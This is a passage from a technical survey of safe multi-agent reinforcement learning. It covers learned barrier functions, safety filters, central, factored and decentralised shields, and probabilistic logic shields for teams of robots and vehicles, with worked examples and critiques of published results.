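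An engineer can enforce the rule with a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and changes it only as much as the rule requires. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) describes such a filter for a single robot. For a team, Ahmadi and colleagues check every joint action and choose the one with the highest immediate reward among those that pass. If each robot has five possible actions, a team of three has 125 joint actions and a team of ten has almost ten million.

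### Why barriers are hard to design by hand

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, which trains the barrier and the policies together. The method is meant for teams in which each agent acts on its own observations and the designer does not have the equations of motion, and so cannot calculate the next value of h before the agents act.

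Limits on braking cause another problem. Suppose the two robots are moving towards each other at 2 metres per second each and can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, so each needs 4 metres to stop. When they are 9 metres apart, the gap minus 2 is still 7, but they will end up 1 metre apart even if both brake fully. A valid barrier must already be negative in that state. In simple cases, the designer can subtract the braking distance from the gap, but this becomes difficult for a vehicle that must also steer or avoid several others.

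The agents also have limited sensing, and their neighbours change. If a third robot comes into range at high speed, an agent's margin may drop suddenly even if its own behaviour has not changed. DGPPO therefore uses a graph neural network, as SS-MARL does. The discrete-time rule compares the barrier's values before and after the step, so it includes the effect of a new arrival. However, no barrier can help if the robots cannot stop within their sensing range.

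### Learning the barrier from a value function

DGPPO obtains its barrier from the worst safety margin that lies ahead. Let m(s) be the current margin, such as the gap minus 2, and let B(s) be the smallest margin from now on if the agents follow their current policies. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign and take the largest future violation, which is equivalent. The definition gives a recursion:

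B(s) = min( m(s), B(s′) )

B(s′) is therefore never below B(s), so B satisfies the barrier condition for every k whenever B(s) ≥ 0. The states with B ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the current policies stay safe for ever. If both robots always brake fully, B is −1 at a distance of 9 metres and +2 at 12 metres. The braking limits need no separate treatment because the recorded runs already stay within them.

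A critic can learn B from recorded runs much as an ordinary critic learns returns, but with a minimum in place of the sum. However, when a policy explores by sampling its actions, an unlucky sample can make B(s′) lower than the critic's estimate for s, even if the estimate is right on average. DGPPO therefore learns the barrier from additional runs in which the agents do not randomise, which requires more simulation.

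The current policies never reduce B, but a positive k gives new policies room to improve by letting them reduce B by up to a fraction k per step. If the new policies obey this limit in every state where B is zero or positive, they never leave that set of states, so they are safe wherever the old policies were. Exact updates of this kind could therefore enlarge the safe set but never shrink it.

### How the barrier changes the policy gradient

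For agent i with observation o, the amount by which a step breaks the rule is

v = max( 0, (1 − k)·B(o) − B(o′) )

where o′ is its next observation. In states where the policy satisfies the barrier condition, DGPPO follows PPO's ordinary task gradient. Where the policy breaks the condition, DGPPO sets the task gradient aside and reduces v. The clipped probability ratio stays the same, so only the advantage changes.

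Suppose a robot can advance, which has a task advantage of +3, or stop, which has a task advantage of −2. B is 2 and k is 0.25, so the next value of B must be at least 1.5. Advancing lowers it to 1.2, which is 0.3 too low. A fixed penalty of weight 1 would only reduce the advantage of advancing to 2.7, so the robot would learn to advance more often. Under DGPPO's rule, the advantages in this state are −0.3 for advancing and 0 for stopping, so the robot learns to stop, however much reward it loses.

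The switch has to apply to every action in a state. A batch often contains only one action from a state, and an implementation that tested each action separately would drop the task advantage of advancing and keep that of stopping. The figure for advancing would then be −0.3 and the figure for stopping −2, so the update would favour advancing. A larger weight on v would fix this example, but the right weight would again depend on the scale of the rewards.

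The switch also cannot remove every conflict between safety and reward, because all states share the network's parameters. An update that increases reward on an open road may also make a vehicle drive less cautiously near a crossing.

The barrier condition accounts for the other agents, unlike MACPO's cost bound. If a moving vehicle approaches a parked one, B falls for both because each is the same distance from the other. Penalising the parked vehicle is useless because that vehicle has nothing to change, but the moving vehicle is also penalised and can learn to keep away.

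Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use barriers more simply, by turning the constraint values under the agents' joint actions into a reward. At a simulated four-way junction, this reward gave better task performance than two hand-designed rewards and was less sensitive to its settings. But the method does not enforce the barrier condition, because a large enough task reward can outweigh the safety reward.

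### Exact and approximate barriers

With an exact barrier, safety follows from the induction above if every agent starts with B ≥ 0 and the joint policy satisfies the condition at every step. Unlike a limit on expected cost, the condition rules out a dangerous approach even if the agent is careful at other times.

A learned barrier weakens this in two ways. If the critic's estimate of B is wrong by up to e, the estimated barrier can stay at zero while the true one is as low as −e. The policy may also break the condition. Suppose it does so by at most δ per step. The shortfalls shrink by a factor of 1 − k at each later step, so their sum is at most

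δ · ( 1 + (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + … ) = δ/k

and the true B never falls below −δ/k − e. With k = 0.25, δ = 0.05 metres and no error in the critic, an extra 0.2 metres of distance is enough, however long the run.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) proves the δ/k bound for a known barrier and robots that can set their velocity directly. The bound requires a maximum for δ over every state the robots visit, but training a network only reduces its average error. An error of 3 metres in one rare state can cause a collision but hardly affect the average.

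To use the average, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the deployed robots visit any set of states at most C times as often as training sampled it. If the robots keep an extra margin ρ, the probability that a given constraint ends in a collision at a given step is then at most

C · E[δ²] / (kρ)²

If the root mean square of δ is 0.005 metres, with k = 0.25, ρ = 0.2 metres and C = 5, the bound is 5 per cent per step. Over twenty steps this adds up to 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The formula is still useful because it shows that an engineer must reduce the average error and improve the coverage of dangerous states.

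DGPPO has no comparable bound on the errors of its learned barrier, and it does not block actions that break the barrier condition. The condition applies in every state, but the gradient is computed from the states in the batch, so states that the agents rarely visit have little influence on training. Policies early in training can also be unsafe.

Even an exact barrier condition applies only to the model used to calculate the next state. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) applies a barrier to a simplified model of a walking robot. It certifies safety only for that model and uses tests to assess the full robot, which may move differently.

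### DGPPO in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on tasks from three simulation engines. In the navigation tasks, agents with simulated laser sensors had to reach goals or form a line without hitting each other or the obstacles. They compared it with versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian and InforMARL.

DGPPO matched the task performance of baselines that ignored the safety constraints and the safety rates of the most conservative baselines. It used the same settings in every environment, which is a practical advantage over penalty and multiplier methods.

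Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*. They trained DGPPO and other methods with three agents, then added more agents without enlarging the map. As the map became more crowded, DGPPO and the other baselines all failed to stay safe. A learned barrier may therefore work well at the density it was trained on but be unreliable at higher densities.

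### A fixed safety controller beneath PPO

HMM, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses multi-agent PPO to learn coordination and a fixed controller to handle safety. Every few steps, each agent's policy chooses a nearby target position. The controller then steers the agent towards the target while keeping its distance from its neighbours above a minimum that includes braking distance. PPO records the chosen target as the action, so its gradient is correct, as it is with a post-posed shield when the batch records the proposed action.

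The controller gives each constraint a slack variable equal to the remaining margin. The slack can shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as the slack does, which has the same effect as the barrier condition. The controller then removes the part of the planned movement that would make the margin and the slack differ. This takes one matrix calculation, whereas the usual barrier filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for such a filter.

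Guo and colleagues prove that the team stays safe if it starts in a safe state and every agent applies the controller. The proof assumes continuous time, known dynamics and a feasible control in every relevant state. It also assumes that the number of constraints at their limit at the same time never exceeds the agent's number of control dimensions. A robot on a flat floor has two control dimensions, so the proof does not cover a robot with three others at the minimum distance from it.

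The agents also cannot observe everything they need to calculate how each margin is changing. According to the proof, their neighbours' positions and velocities are enough. But the braking distance depends on the closing speed, so for robots that control their acceleration, the calculation also needs the neighbour's current acceleration. The neighbour is choosing that acceleration at the same moment, partly in response to the first robot.

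The tests measured the percentage of agents that stayed safe for a whole run, and the percentage that also reached their goals:

| Task | Safe: controller alone | Safe: HMM | Success: controller alone | Success: HMM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6 | 99.8 | 49.2 | 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8 | 99.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Form a line | 96.9 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 85.8 |
| Steer bicycle-like vehicles | 97.2 | 98.6 | 54.7 | 64.7 |
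| Fly drones, simple dynamics | 99.6 | 99.8 | 42.9 | 93.7 |
| Fly drones, full dynamics | 98.6 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 99.2 |

The learned policy raised the success rate by 38 to 51 percentage points on three of the six tasks and by 1 to 10 points on the other three. It also improved safety, which should not have been possible if the controller's guarantee had held exactly. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, limited observation and the fact that the controller considers only the nearest neighbours. A policy that keeps agents out of crowded places probably makes these limitations less likely to cause violations.

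HMM stayed nearly fully safe with up to 21 agents or obstacles. Its controller is less suitable for tasks that require contact, such as pushing a package.

A hard safety layer can also stop agents from finishing their task. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) reports no collisions at any team size in tests of a different barrier layer, but the success rate fell from 88 to 68 per cent as the team grew. The first agents to arrive filled the space around the goals, and the others waited outside until time ran out.

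### Training with a filter and running without it

A filter for the whole team needs every agent's state and proposed action. With 20 agents, the filter used by Gadipudi and colleagues took 16.9 milliseconds per step, about a third of the time available. They therefore used it only in training and trained the policies to work without it. Agents trained behind the filter with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, had collisions in 98 per cent of episodes when the filter was simply switched off. The critic had overvalued their unsafe proposals because the filter had corrected them during training.

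Gadipudi and colleagues replaced soft actor-critic with a method that learns only from the actions the filter allowed. They also generated artificial states in which agents were close to a collision, because filtered runs lack such states. They used the filter to find a safe action in each and trained the policy to imitate those actions.

With the new method, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with one or three agents. CBF-RL, which adds a barrier-based reward during filtered training, had collisions in up to 44 per cent of episodes in the same tests. The new method was less reliable when each agent observed the whole scene, with collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes with three agents and four obstacles. A local policy trained with three agents also ran in teams of up to twenty, at 0.6 milliseconds per agent, but stayed free of collisions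 only in teams of up to eight.

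## Shields for several agents

Whether a vehicle can safely pull out at a junction may depend on what another vehicle does at the same moment. A shield for several agents must therefore check their actions together, or restrict each agent so that every combination of the remaining actions is safe. Checking the actions together leaves the agents more freedom but requires communication at every step.

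### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends Alshiekh and colleagues' blocking shield to teams. It treats the team as one player in the safety game. The shield allows any joint action that keeps the team in the winning region W. The shield replaces any other joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents whose actions it changed.

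For example, two robots in a corridor can each move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right, but they must never share a cell or swap places. When the blue robot is in the cell directly left of the orange one, the shield blocks three of the nine joint actions: blue moving right while orange stays, orange moving left while blue stays, and both moving towards each other. If orange tries to move left while blue stays, the shield keeps orange in its cell and penalises it. Moving blue left instead would also have prevented the collision by changing only one action, so the rule for choosing between these corrections affects which robot learns to give way.

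A central shield guarantees that no violation occurs at any step, during or after training. As with one agent, this requires a correct abstraction of the environment and a starting state in W. Every agent must also send its proposed action to the shield and carry out the reply within the same step. The shield blocks only joint actions that could make a violation unavoidable, so it restricts the agents no more than the guarantee requires. The main difficulty is that computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

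They tested the shields with Q-learning and other algorithms, but not with PPO. PPO can treat a central shield as part of the environment if each agent records the action it proposed. Building the shield into the policies as a mask is harder. For two agents, the masked joint policy would be

π+(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁) · π₂(a₂) / Z

for permitted joint actions and zero for all others, where Z is the total probability of the permitted ones. Since Z depends on both policies, agent 1 needs agent 2's action probabilities to compute its own gradient, ∇log π₁(a₁) − ∇log Z. The agents also can no longer choose independently. Suppose two vehicles must take different lanes and each initially chooses left or right with equal probability. The masked joint policy gives left-right and right-left a probability of 0.5 each, and no pair of independent policies can produce that distribution.

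### A shield for each region

To reduce the computation, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divided the state space among several factored shields, each controlling whichever agents are in its region. In a corridor of six cells, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. A robot can then move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield allows it to leave and the first allows it to enter. Otherwise it stays where it is.

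Each shield accounts for the chance that the other will block a move. The shield for cell 4 does not let a robot in cell 5 move there until the robot in cell 4 has left. This also prevents two robots from swapping places across the border. Within a region, the shield checks the joint action, which again guarantees that no violation occurs at any step. However, the method needs a default action that is always safe, such as staying put. A vehicle travelling at speed has no such action, because it cannot stop within one step.

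A factored shield needs to observe only its own region, and it communicates with a neighbouring shield only when an agent wants to cross the border. The computation depends on how many agents one region can hold, not on the size of the whole team. However, factoring makes the shields block some safe actions at the borders. For example, a line of robots cannot cross a border together, even if every robot would move out of the way in time. Engineers also have to choose the regions, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand.

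They compared the two arrangements on four maps where two robots had to reach their targets without colliding. The learning algorithm was CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which agents take account of each other only where conflicts arise. These are averages from the evaluation after 1,000 training episodes, over ten runs:

| Map | Steps: no shield | Steps: central shield | Steps: factored shields | Collisions without a shield |
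|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ISR | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 0.20 |
| MIT | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 0.90 |
| SUNY | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 0.30 |

Neither arrangement allowed any collisions. The factored shields were slower than the central one on every map, probably because of delays at the borders. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues separately tried to prevent collisions by raising the penalty for them. Independent Q-learners still collided on some maps, and on two maps a high penalty made them stop pursuing their targets.

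Factored shields also worked with four agents, too many for a central shield. Over 20,000 training episodes with MADDPG, a deep learning algorithm for teams, unshielded agents collided about 207 times on one navigation task and 14,419 times on another. Shielded agents never collided, though they earned less reward on the second task.

### Shields that need no communication

Both arrangements assume that messages arrive instantly. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into individual shields that work without messages. The agents can then act on their own if two conditions hold.

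The permitted actions must be Cartesian, meaning that each agent has its own list and every combination of actions from the lists is safe. Listing every action that appears in some safe joint action does not guarantee this. In the lane example, both vehicles would then have both lanes on their lists and could choose the same one. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as a loss of coordination information.

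The shield must also be unambiguous, so that each agent can work out the shield's next internal state without seeing what the others did. For example, several agents might each control a water valve and see only the flow through the pipes. If an open valve sometimes lets no water through, the agents cannot tell from a dry pipe whether another agent has closed its valve. A shield whose state depends on whether that valve was closed would then be ambiguous.

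The algorithm starts with one safe joint action for each combination of shield state and observation. It then tries to add individual actions one at a time. It accepts an action if every joint action it would allow is safe and leaves the next shield state unambiguous.

Suppose the blue and orange robots have one empty cell between them. A central shield blocks only the joint action in which both enter that cell, leaving eight of the nine. The decomposition starts by permitting each robot only to stay. It then adds blue's moves to the left and right, which are safe because orange can still only stay. It rejects orange's move to the left, because blue might enter the same cell, and accepts its move to the right. Blue now has three permitted actions and orange has two, so six joint actions remain. Only blue may enter the empty cell, whereas only orange could have entered it if the algorithm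 had considered orange first.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields together enforce everything the central shield enforced. The agents don't need to communicate once the shields are in place, but each must be able to work out the same description of the situation, such as the robots' relative positions, from its own observations. This excludes many problems in which agents see different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues work on partially observable settings.

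On the same four maps, each of the two agents had five actions, giving 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted an average of 23.30 per shield state and the decentralised one 22.07. The decentralised shield therefore blocked over 70 per cent more joint actions on average (2.93 against 1.70), though Melcer and colleagues describe it as not much more restrictive. The extra blocked actions occur when the agents are close together, which is when they most need room to manoeuvre.

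With independent Q-learning, neither the central nor the decentralised shield allowed any violations. Melcer and colleagues found no consistent difference in return, but when starting positions were random, returns were noticeably lower with the decentralised shield on two maps. They were 80.3 on Pentagon, compared with 88.4 for the central shield, and 73.1 on SUNY, compared with 78.1. Both differences were more than twice their standard errors.

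Another experiment used two particles that had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. From random starting positions, unshielded agents averaged 115.7 violations during testing. Agents with either a central or a decentralised shield had none, because the shield's internal state tracked speed from earlier changes in position. The agents' reward was 80.5 with the decentralised shield, 70.8 with the central one and 33.2 without a shield.

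A decentralised shield is the easiest of the three to use with PPO. An agent's permitted actions do not depend on what the others choose at that step, so each agent can mask its own softmax. The joint policy remains a product of individual policies, so each agent can compute its gradient and probability ratio without knowing the others' probabilities.

The method still starts from a central shield, whose size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. The shield for the two-agent maps had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the one with momentum had 170,348. They also report that several early versions of their abstractions contained subtle but serious errors. Such errors can make the central shield faulty, and decomposing it then produces faulty individual shields.

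#### Learning the shields along with the policy

When no model of the environment is available, agents can learn their shields from experience. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), train a network Fi for each agent to give every action a score between 0 and 1. The shield permits actions that score above 0.5. A further network D scores joint actions, and the method combines them as follows:

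F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min over agents of Fi(s, aᵢ) )

Training moves F towards 1 for joint actions that proved safe and towards 0.01 for those that caused a violation. F is never smaller than the lowest individual score, so it can be close to zero only if at least one agent's score is too. That agent's shield then blocks its part of the unsafe joint action. In the lane example, vehicle 1 might learn to score left as 1 and right as 0, while vehicle 2 learns the opposite. The reverse arrangement is also safe, and D can record this even if neither vehicle's shield permits it.

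If F matched the true outcomes exactly, the individual shields would prevent every violation. A learned F is only approximate, and the agents must cause violations before it can learn from them. Melcer and colleagues therefore report that their method greatly reduces violations, not that it eliminates them. The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action, which may not hold for vehicles that need time to brake.

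When multi-agent PPO is combined with learned masks, it may make an unsafe action far more likely than the alternatives before the shield learns to block it. Melcer and colleagues saw probability ratios of around 10²⁰⁰. When the shield then blocked the action, the policy had to choose among actions to which it had given almost no probability, which led to extreme gradients and numerical errors. To prevent this, they remove the gradient that would push an action's logit further from the others once the gap exceeds 20, a probability ratio of about 500 million. An additional loss pulls the logits of blocked actions towards that of the least likely permitted action.

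### A logic shield for each agent

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2025) gives each agent its own version of Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield. In its shielded independent PPO, each agent's ProbLog program reweights the probabilities of that agent's actions before the agent samples one. The shields exchange no messages and do not check the joint action.

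"Safe" is broader here than in the work on collisions, and covers any rule in the program, including one that an agent should cooperate. Chatterji and Acar want shields to guide agents towards a particular Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Many games have several equilibria, some much better for everyone than others.

#### The proposition and its proof

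Definition 3.1 compares a shielded joint policy with the base joint policy. The shielded one is "at least as safe" if

P_πi+(safe|s) ≥ P_πi(safe|s) for every agent i and every reachable state s

where each agent's own shield supplies both probabilities. It is "strictly safer" if, in addition, the inequality is strict for at least one agent in at least one state. Proposition 3.2 states that the shielded joint policy is always at least as safe as the base joint policy, and strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy violates its shield.

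The first claim follows from a result by Yang and colleagues, who showed that reweighting never lowers a policy's safety as measured by its own safety model. Applying this result to each agent separately gives the inequality for every agent and state, which is what Definition 3.1 requires.

The second claim is false as stated. The proof assumes that reweighting makes any policy safer unless it is already perfectly safe. But if all the actions a policy might take are equally unsafe, the variance of their safety is zero and reweighting changes nothing, even though the policy violates its shield.

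Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that their shields do not guarantee safety at every step, and say that shielded agents are safer "in expectation". They compare their proof with the one for factored shields. The important difference is that a factored shield checks the joint action of all the agents in its region, while Definition 3.1 does not include a joint action.

#### Why joint safety can fall

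The following counterexample is constructed here and is not from Chatterji and Acar. Two vehicles must choose different lanes, and each starts by choosing left or right with probability 0.5. Each vehicle's shield gives the left lane a safety of 0.8 and the right lane 0.2. Reweighting raises the probability of choosing left to

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Each shield now computes a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 that its vehicle is safe. The vehicles are actually safe only if one goes left and the other right, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

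| | Without shields | With shields |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability that each vehicle chooses left | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Safety according to each shield | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| True probability of different lanes | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The shielded joint policy is "strictly safer" under Definition 3.1, although the vehicles are more likely to choose the same lane. The safety term in the gradient makes this worse because it also favours the left lane. If training raises each base policy's probability of choosing left to 0.8, the shielded probability becomes 0.94. Each shield's safety estimate rises to 0.76, while true joint safety falls to 0.11.

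Each shield's ratings are wrong because the other vehicle's shield has the same preference; they would be correct if the other vehicle chose the right-hand lane 80 per cent of the time. More accurate ratings would not solve the problem. When the other vehicle chooses at random, both lanes have a true safety of 0.5, so an accurate shield would leave the policy unchanged. The vehicles need different rules, such as one shield that favours left and one that favours right. With the same strength of preference, this would give a true joint safety of 0.68.

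Making each agent more likely to comply improves joint safety if the team's requirement is a set of separate requirements, such as speed limits, that each depend only on the state and one agent's action. If the agents choose independently, the probability that all comply is the product of their individual probabilities, so raising each one raises the product. But collisions and blocked junctions depend on the agents' combined actions. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) note in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that safety requirements are typically global, while individual shields ensure only local properties. Shields built on assumptions about the other agents are meant to close this gap.

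### Tests in cooperative games

Chatterji and Acar first tested their PPO code on a single-agent task, balancing a pole on a cart that had to stay near the centre of the track. The shield treated outward moves as less safe the further the cart was from the centre. Unshielded PPO ended with an average safety of about 0.88, while the shielded agents became almost perfectly safe within ten episodes but earned less reward. The shield's own program supplied these safety scores, as it did in the team experiments, so they measure how well the agents followed that program.

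#### Stag-Hunt

In Stag-Hunt, two agents each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Each earns 4 if both hunt the stag. Hunting a hare always earns 2, and hunting the stag alone is penalised. Unshielded independent PPO agents settled on hares and earned 2 per round, whereas shielded agents hunted the stag together and earned 4.

This result follows from the shield, whose only rule is that hunting a hare is unsafe. Hunting the stag therefore has a shielded probability of 1, whatever probabilities the base policy assigns. Its log probability is 0 for every setting of the network's parameters, so both parts of the policy gradient are zero and PPO learns nothing about which animal to hunt. If the shield were removed, the agents would not have learned to cooperate.

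Another shield was supposed to guide the agents towards the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts the stag 60 per cent of the time. It gives an action a lower safety value the further the action's recent frequency is from its target. If an agent has recently hunted the stag in 80 per cent of rounds, stag hunting is 20 percentage points above its target and hare hunting is 20 points below. Both actions therefore have a safety value of 0.8. With only two actions, the differences are always equal in size, so the shield as printed never changes the policy, and its safety term has no gradient.

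Chatterji and Acar nevertheless report that agents with this shield adopted the mixed strategy, though with high variability. If they did, something other than the printed program must have caused it. The rewards are weak evidence that they did, because the mixed equilibrium earns an average of 2 per round, the same as always hunting hares.

#### Centipede

In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and the shared pot grows each time they continue. Whoever stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other player gets half the pot minus 1. The usual prediction is that the first player will stop at once, because each expects the other to stop at the next turn.

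The shield in this game permits only continuing, so shielded agents played all 50 steps from the start. Unshielded PPO agents sometimes learned to play all 50 within 500 episodes, and Chatterji and Acar expect that all of them would have with more training. The printed payoffs help explain why agents learn to continue. The pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time a player continues, so the last player to move earns 50.5 whether they stop or continue. If that player continues, continuing is also the better choice at every earlier step.

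A shield can still help exploration here. Two agents that choose at random both continue only a quarter of the time, so they rarely reach the later rounds. Most unshielded Q-learning agents stopped early, whereas the shielded ones continued from the start.

#### The public goods game

The shield has less influence in the public goods game. Each of two agents has 2 coins and may keep them or put them in a common pot, which the game multiplies by f and divides equally. An agent gets back f coins from its own contribution, whatever the other agent does, so it gains by contributing only if f is above 2, although the pair gains whenever f is above 1.

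The agents see a new f in every round, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The shield uses the average f so far. If that average is at least 1, it favours contributing; otherwise, it favours keeping the coins. Its influence is strongest when the current f is close to the average. When f is one standard deviation from the average, the shield raises a 50 per cent probability of the recommended action to only 59 per cent.

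Unshielded PPO agents learned to respond to the current f in their own interest, while shielded agents largely followed the average. Chatterji and Acar report that shielded agents earned as much as unshielded ones or more, except when the mean of f was 0.5. The payoffs give the following expected rewards per agent and round if both agents follow the same rule exactly:

| Mean of f | Contribute when f is above 2 | Follow the shield's recommendation | Contribute when f is above 1 |
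|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| 2.5 | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.06 |
| 5.0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The recommendation clearly helps only at a mean of 2.5. At 1.5, where individual and shared interests conflict most often, it does no better than self-interest. A shield that recommended contributing whenever the current f is above 1 would do at least as well in every case, and the agents already have the information it needs.

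#### Markov Stag-Hunt

Markov Stag-Hunt moves the choice between cooperation and safety to a 5-by-5 grid. Two agents can harvest plants for 2 points each or enter the stag's cell together for 10 points each. An agent that attacks the stag alone loses 2 points. Every episode lasts 200 steps, and training ran for 500 episodes with three random seeds.

Chatterji and Acar compared two shields. The strong shield requires each agent to approach the stag, wait beside it until the other arrives, and then attack. The weak shield applies only when both agents are next to the stag, and requires them to attack.

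Unshielded agents mostly harvested plants. With the weak shield, agents harvested about as many plants and also averaged 14 successful joint hunts per episode by the end of training. With the strong shield, they hunted more stags and harvested fewer plants, and their rewards were about ten times those under the weak shield. The strong shield's sensors are all binary, so its rules permit only one or two moves in most situations. Its high rate of cooperation therefore comes mainly from a programmed hunting strategy. The weak shield gives better evidence of learning, because the agents still had to find their own way to the stag.

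Agents with the weak shield received more penalties for hunting alone as training went on, and agents with the strong shield received a similar number. The weak shield does not prevent lone attacks, because the program gives attacking and waiting the same safety of 1 when only one agent is beside the stag. The reward also encourages the risk, since one successful hunt makes up for five failed ones. If a failed hunt meant a serious injury, the increase in lone attacks would be a bad outcome despite the higher reward.

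The strong shield does require a lone agent to wait, so its penalties are harder to explain. One possible cause is that the sensors count diagonal cells as adjacent. An agent diagonal to the stag would then need two moves to reach it, while an agent directly beside it would need only one. Both shields would require an attack, and the closer agent would arrive alone even though both agents had followed their rules.

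##### Shielding only one agent

In another test, only one of the two agents had the strong shield. With separate networks, the pair hunted more stags and harvested fewer plants than two unshielded agents. They also incurred more penalties for hunting alone, so their total reward was about the same. A more predictable partner may have made it easier for the unshielded agent to learn to hunt. Sharing a critic made little further difference.

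When the agents shared both the critic and the policy network, they hunted far more stags and earned much more reward, but the results varied widely between seeds. Two fully shielded agents still did better than any partly shielded pair. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the shielded and unshielded agents may update the shared network in different directions, but say the effect needs further analysis. It is not obvious why sharing the policy helped so much, because whenever the strong shield leaves the shielded agent only one permitted action, that agent's policy gradient is zero and its experience in that state does not train the shared policy to hunt.

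## Guarantees when the other agents learn for themselves

Suppose vehicles A and B meet repeatedly at a junction, and an unsafe event happens whenever both go. A goes with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1, so both go in 4 per cent of their meetings, which is below A's limit of 5 per cent. B then learns that going saves time and raises its probability to 0.3. Both now go in 12 per cent of meetings, so A exceeds its limit although its policy has not changed.

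B's policy is part of A's environment. The probability that A's action a leads from state s to state s′ is an average over what B might do:

P_A(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π_B(b|s) · P(s′|s,a,b)

A's expected reward and cost at each step depend on B's policy, so A faces a different decision process each time B updates that policy. A's recorded data and critics still describe the old process. CPO's cost test and PPO's clip do not help, because they apply only to changes in A's own policy.

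A safety guarantee for A therefore needs an assumption about B, and researchers use three:

- **B keeps its current policy.** A then has an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, and the single-agent results apply until B's next update.
- **B follows the same procedure as A.** MACPO's theorem is of this kind, although its Lemma 4.3 overlooks part of the other agents' effect on cost. Decentralised shields also belong here, because their guarantee holds only if every agent uses its shield.
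- **B may do anything.** A's guarantee then still holds if B is a human driver, a faulty vehicle or another company's learning algorithm.

### What safety against any behaviour costs

In the earlier version of the junction, the vehicles share a return of 10 if exactly one goes, 4 if both wait and 0 if both go. The only unsafe outcome is both going. If A must be safe whatever B does, it can never go, and the same applies to B.

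| What the shields may rely on | Permitted pairs (A, B) | Best return |
|---|---|---:|
| Nothing | wait–wait | 4 |
| B always waits | wait–wait, go–wait | 10 |
| A central shield checks both actions | wait–wait, go–wait, wait–go | 10 |

Requiring safety against any behaviour removes the two good pairs from the three safe ones. A single commitment by B is enough to recover the best return.

A limit on expected cost relaxes this only slightly. If the limit is 0.05 and B might always go, A can go with probability at most 0.05. If both vehicles follow this rule, the expected return is 4.56 and both go in only 0.25 per cent of meetings, a twentieth of what the limit allows. If each could rely on the other to use the same policy, both could go with probability 0.22, for an expected return of 5.88.

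Some tasks leave an agent with no permitted action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a warehouse where an empty robot must not block one carrying a requested shelf. In some positions, the two robots must make compatible moves at the same step, and no move by the empty robot is safe against every move by the other.

### Shields that rely on each other

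Assume-guarantee shielding recovers some of the lost freedom. Each agent's shield enforces its own property and may rely on those that other agents' shields enforce. Brorholt and colleagues order the agents and let each shield rely only on the shields of earlier agents.

The engineer first computes a shield for agent 1 that keeps its property φ₁ true whatever the other agents do. The engineer then removes from the model every joint action that could make a violation of φ₁ unavoidable, and computes a shield for agent 2 that keeps φ₂ true in this smaller model. Agent 3's shield may rely on both φ₁ and φ₂, and so on. The engineer chooses properties that together imply the safety requirement for the whole team. If every agent runs its shield, all the properties hold, and therefore so does the team's requirement.

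The proof works because removing possible behaviour cannot create a new violation. Once the first shields are running, the smaller model includes everything the real team can do, so anything that agent 3's shield guarantees in the model also holds for the real team.

The shields work without communication, so each must rely on what its own agent observes. Like other shields under partial observability, each shield treats an observation as safe only if every state consistent with that observation is safe.

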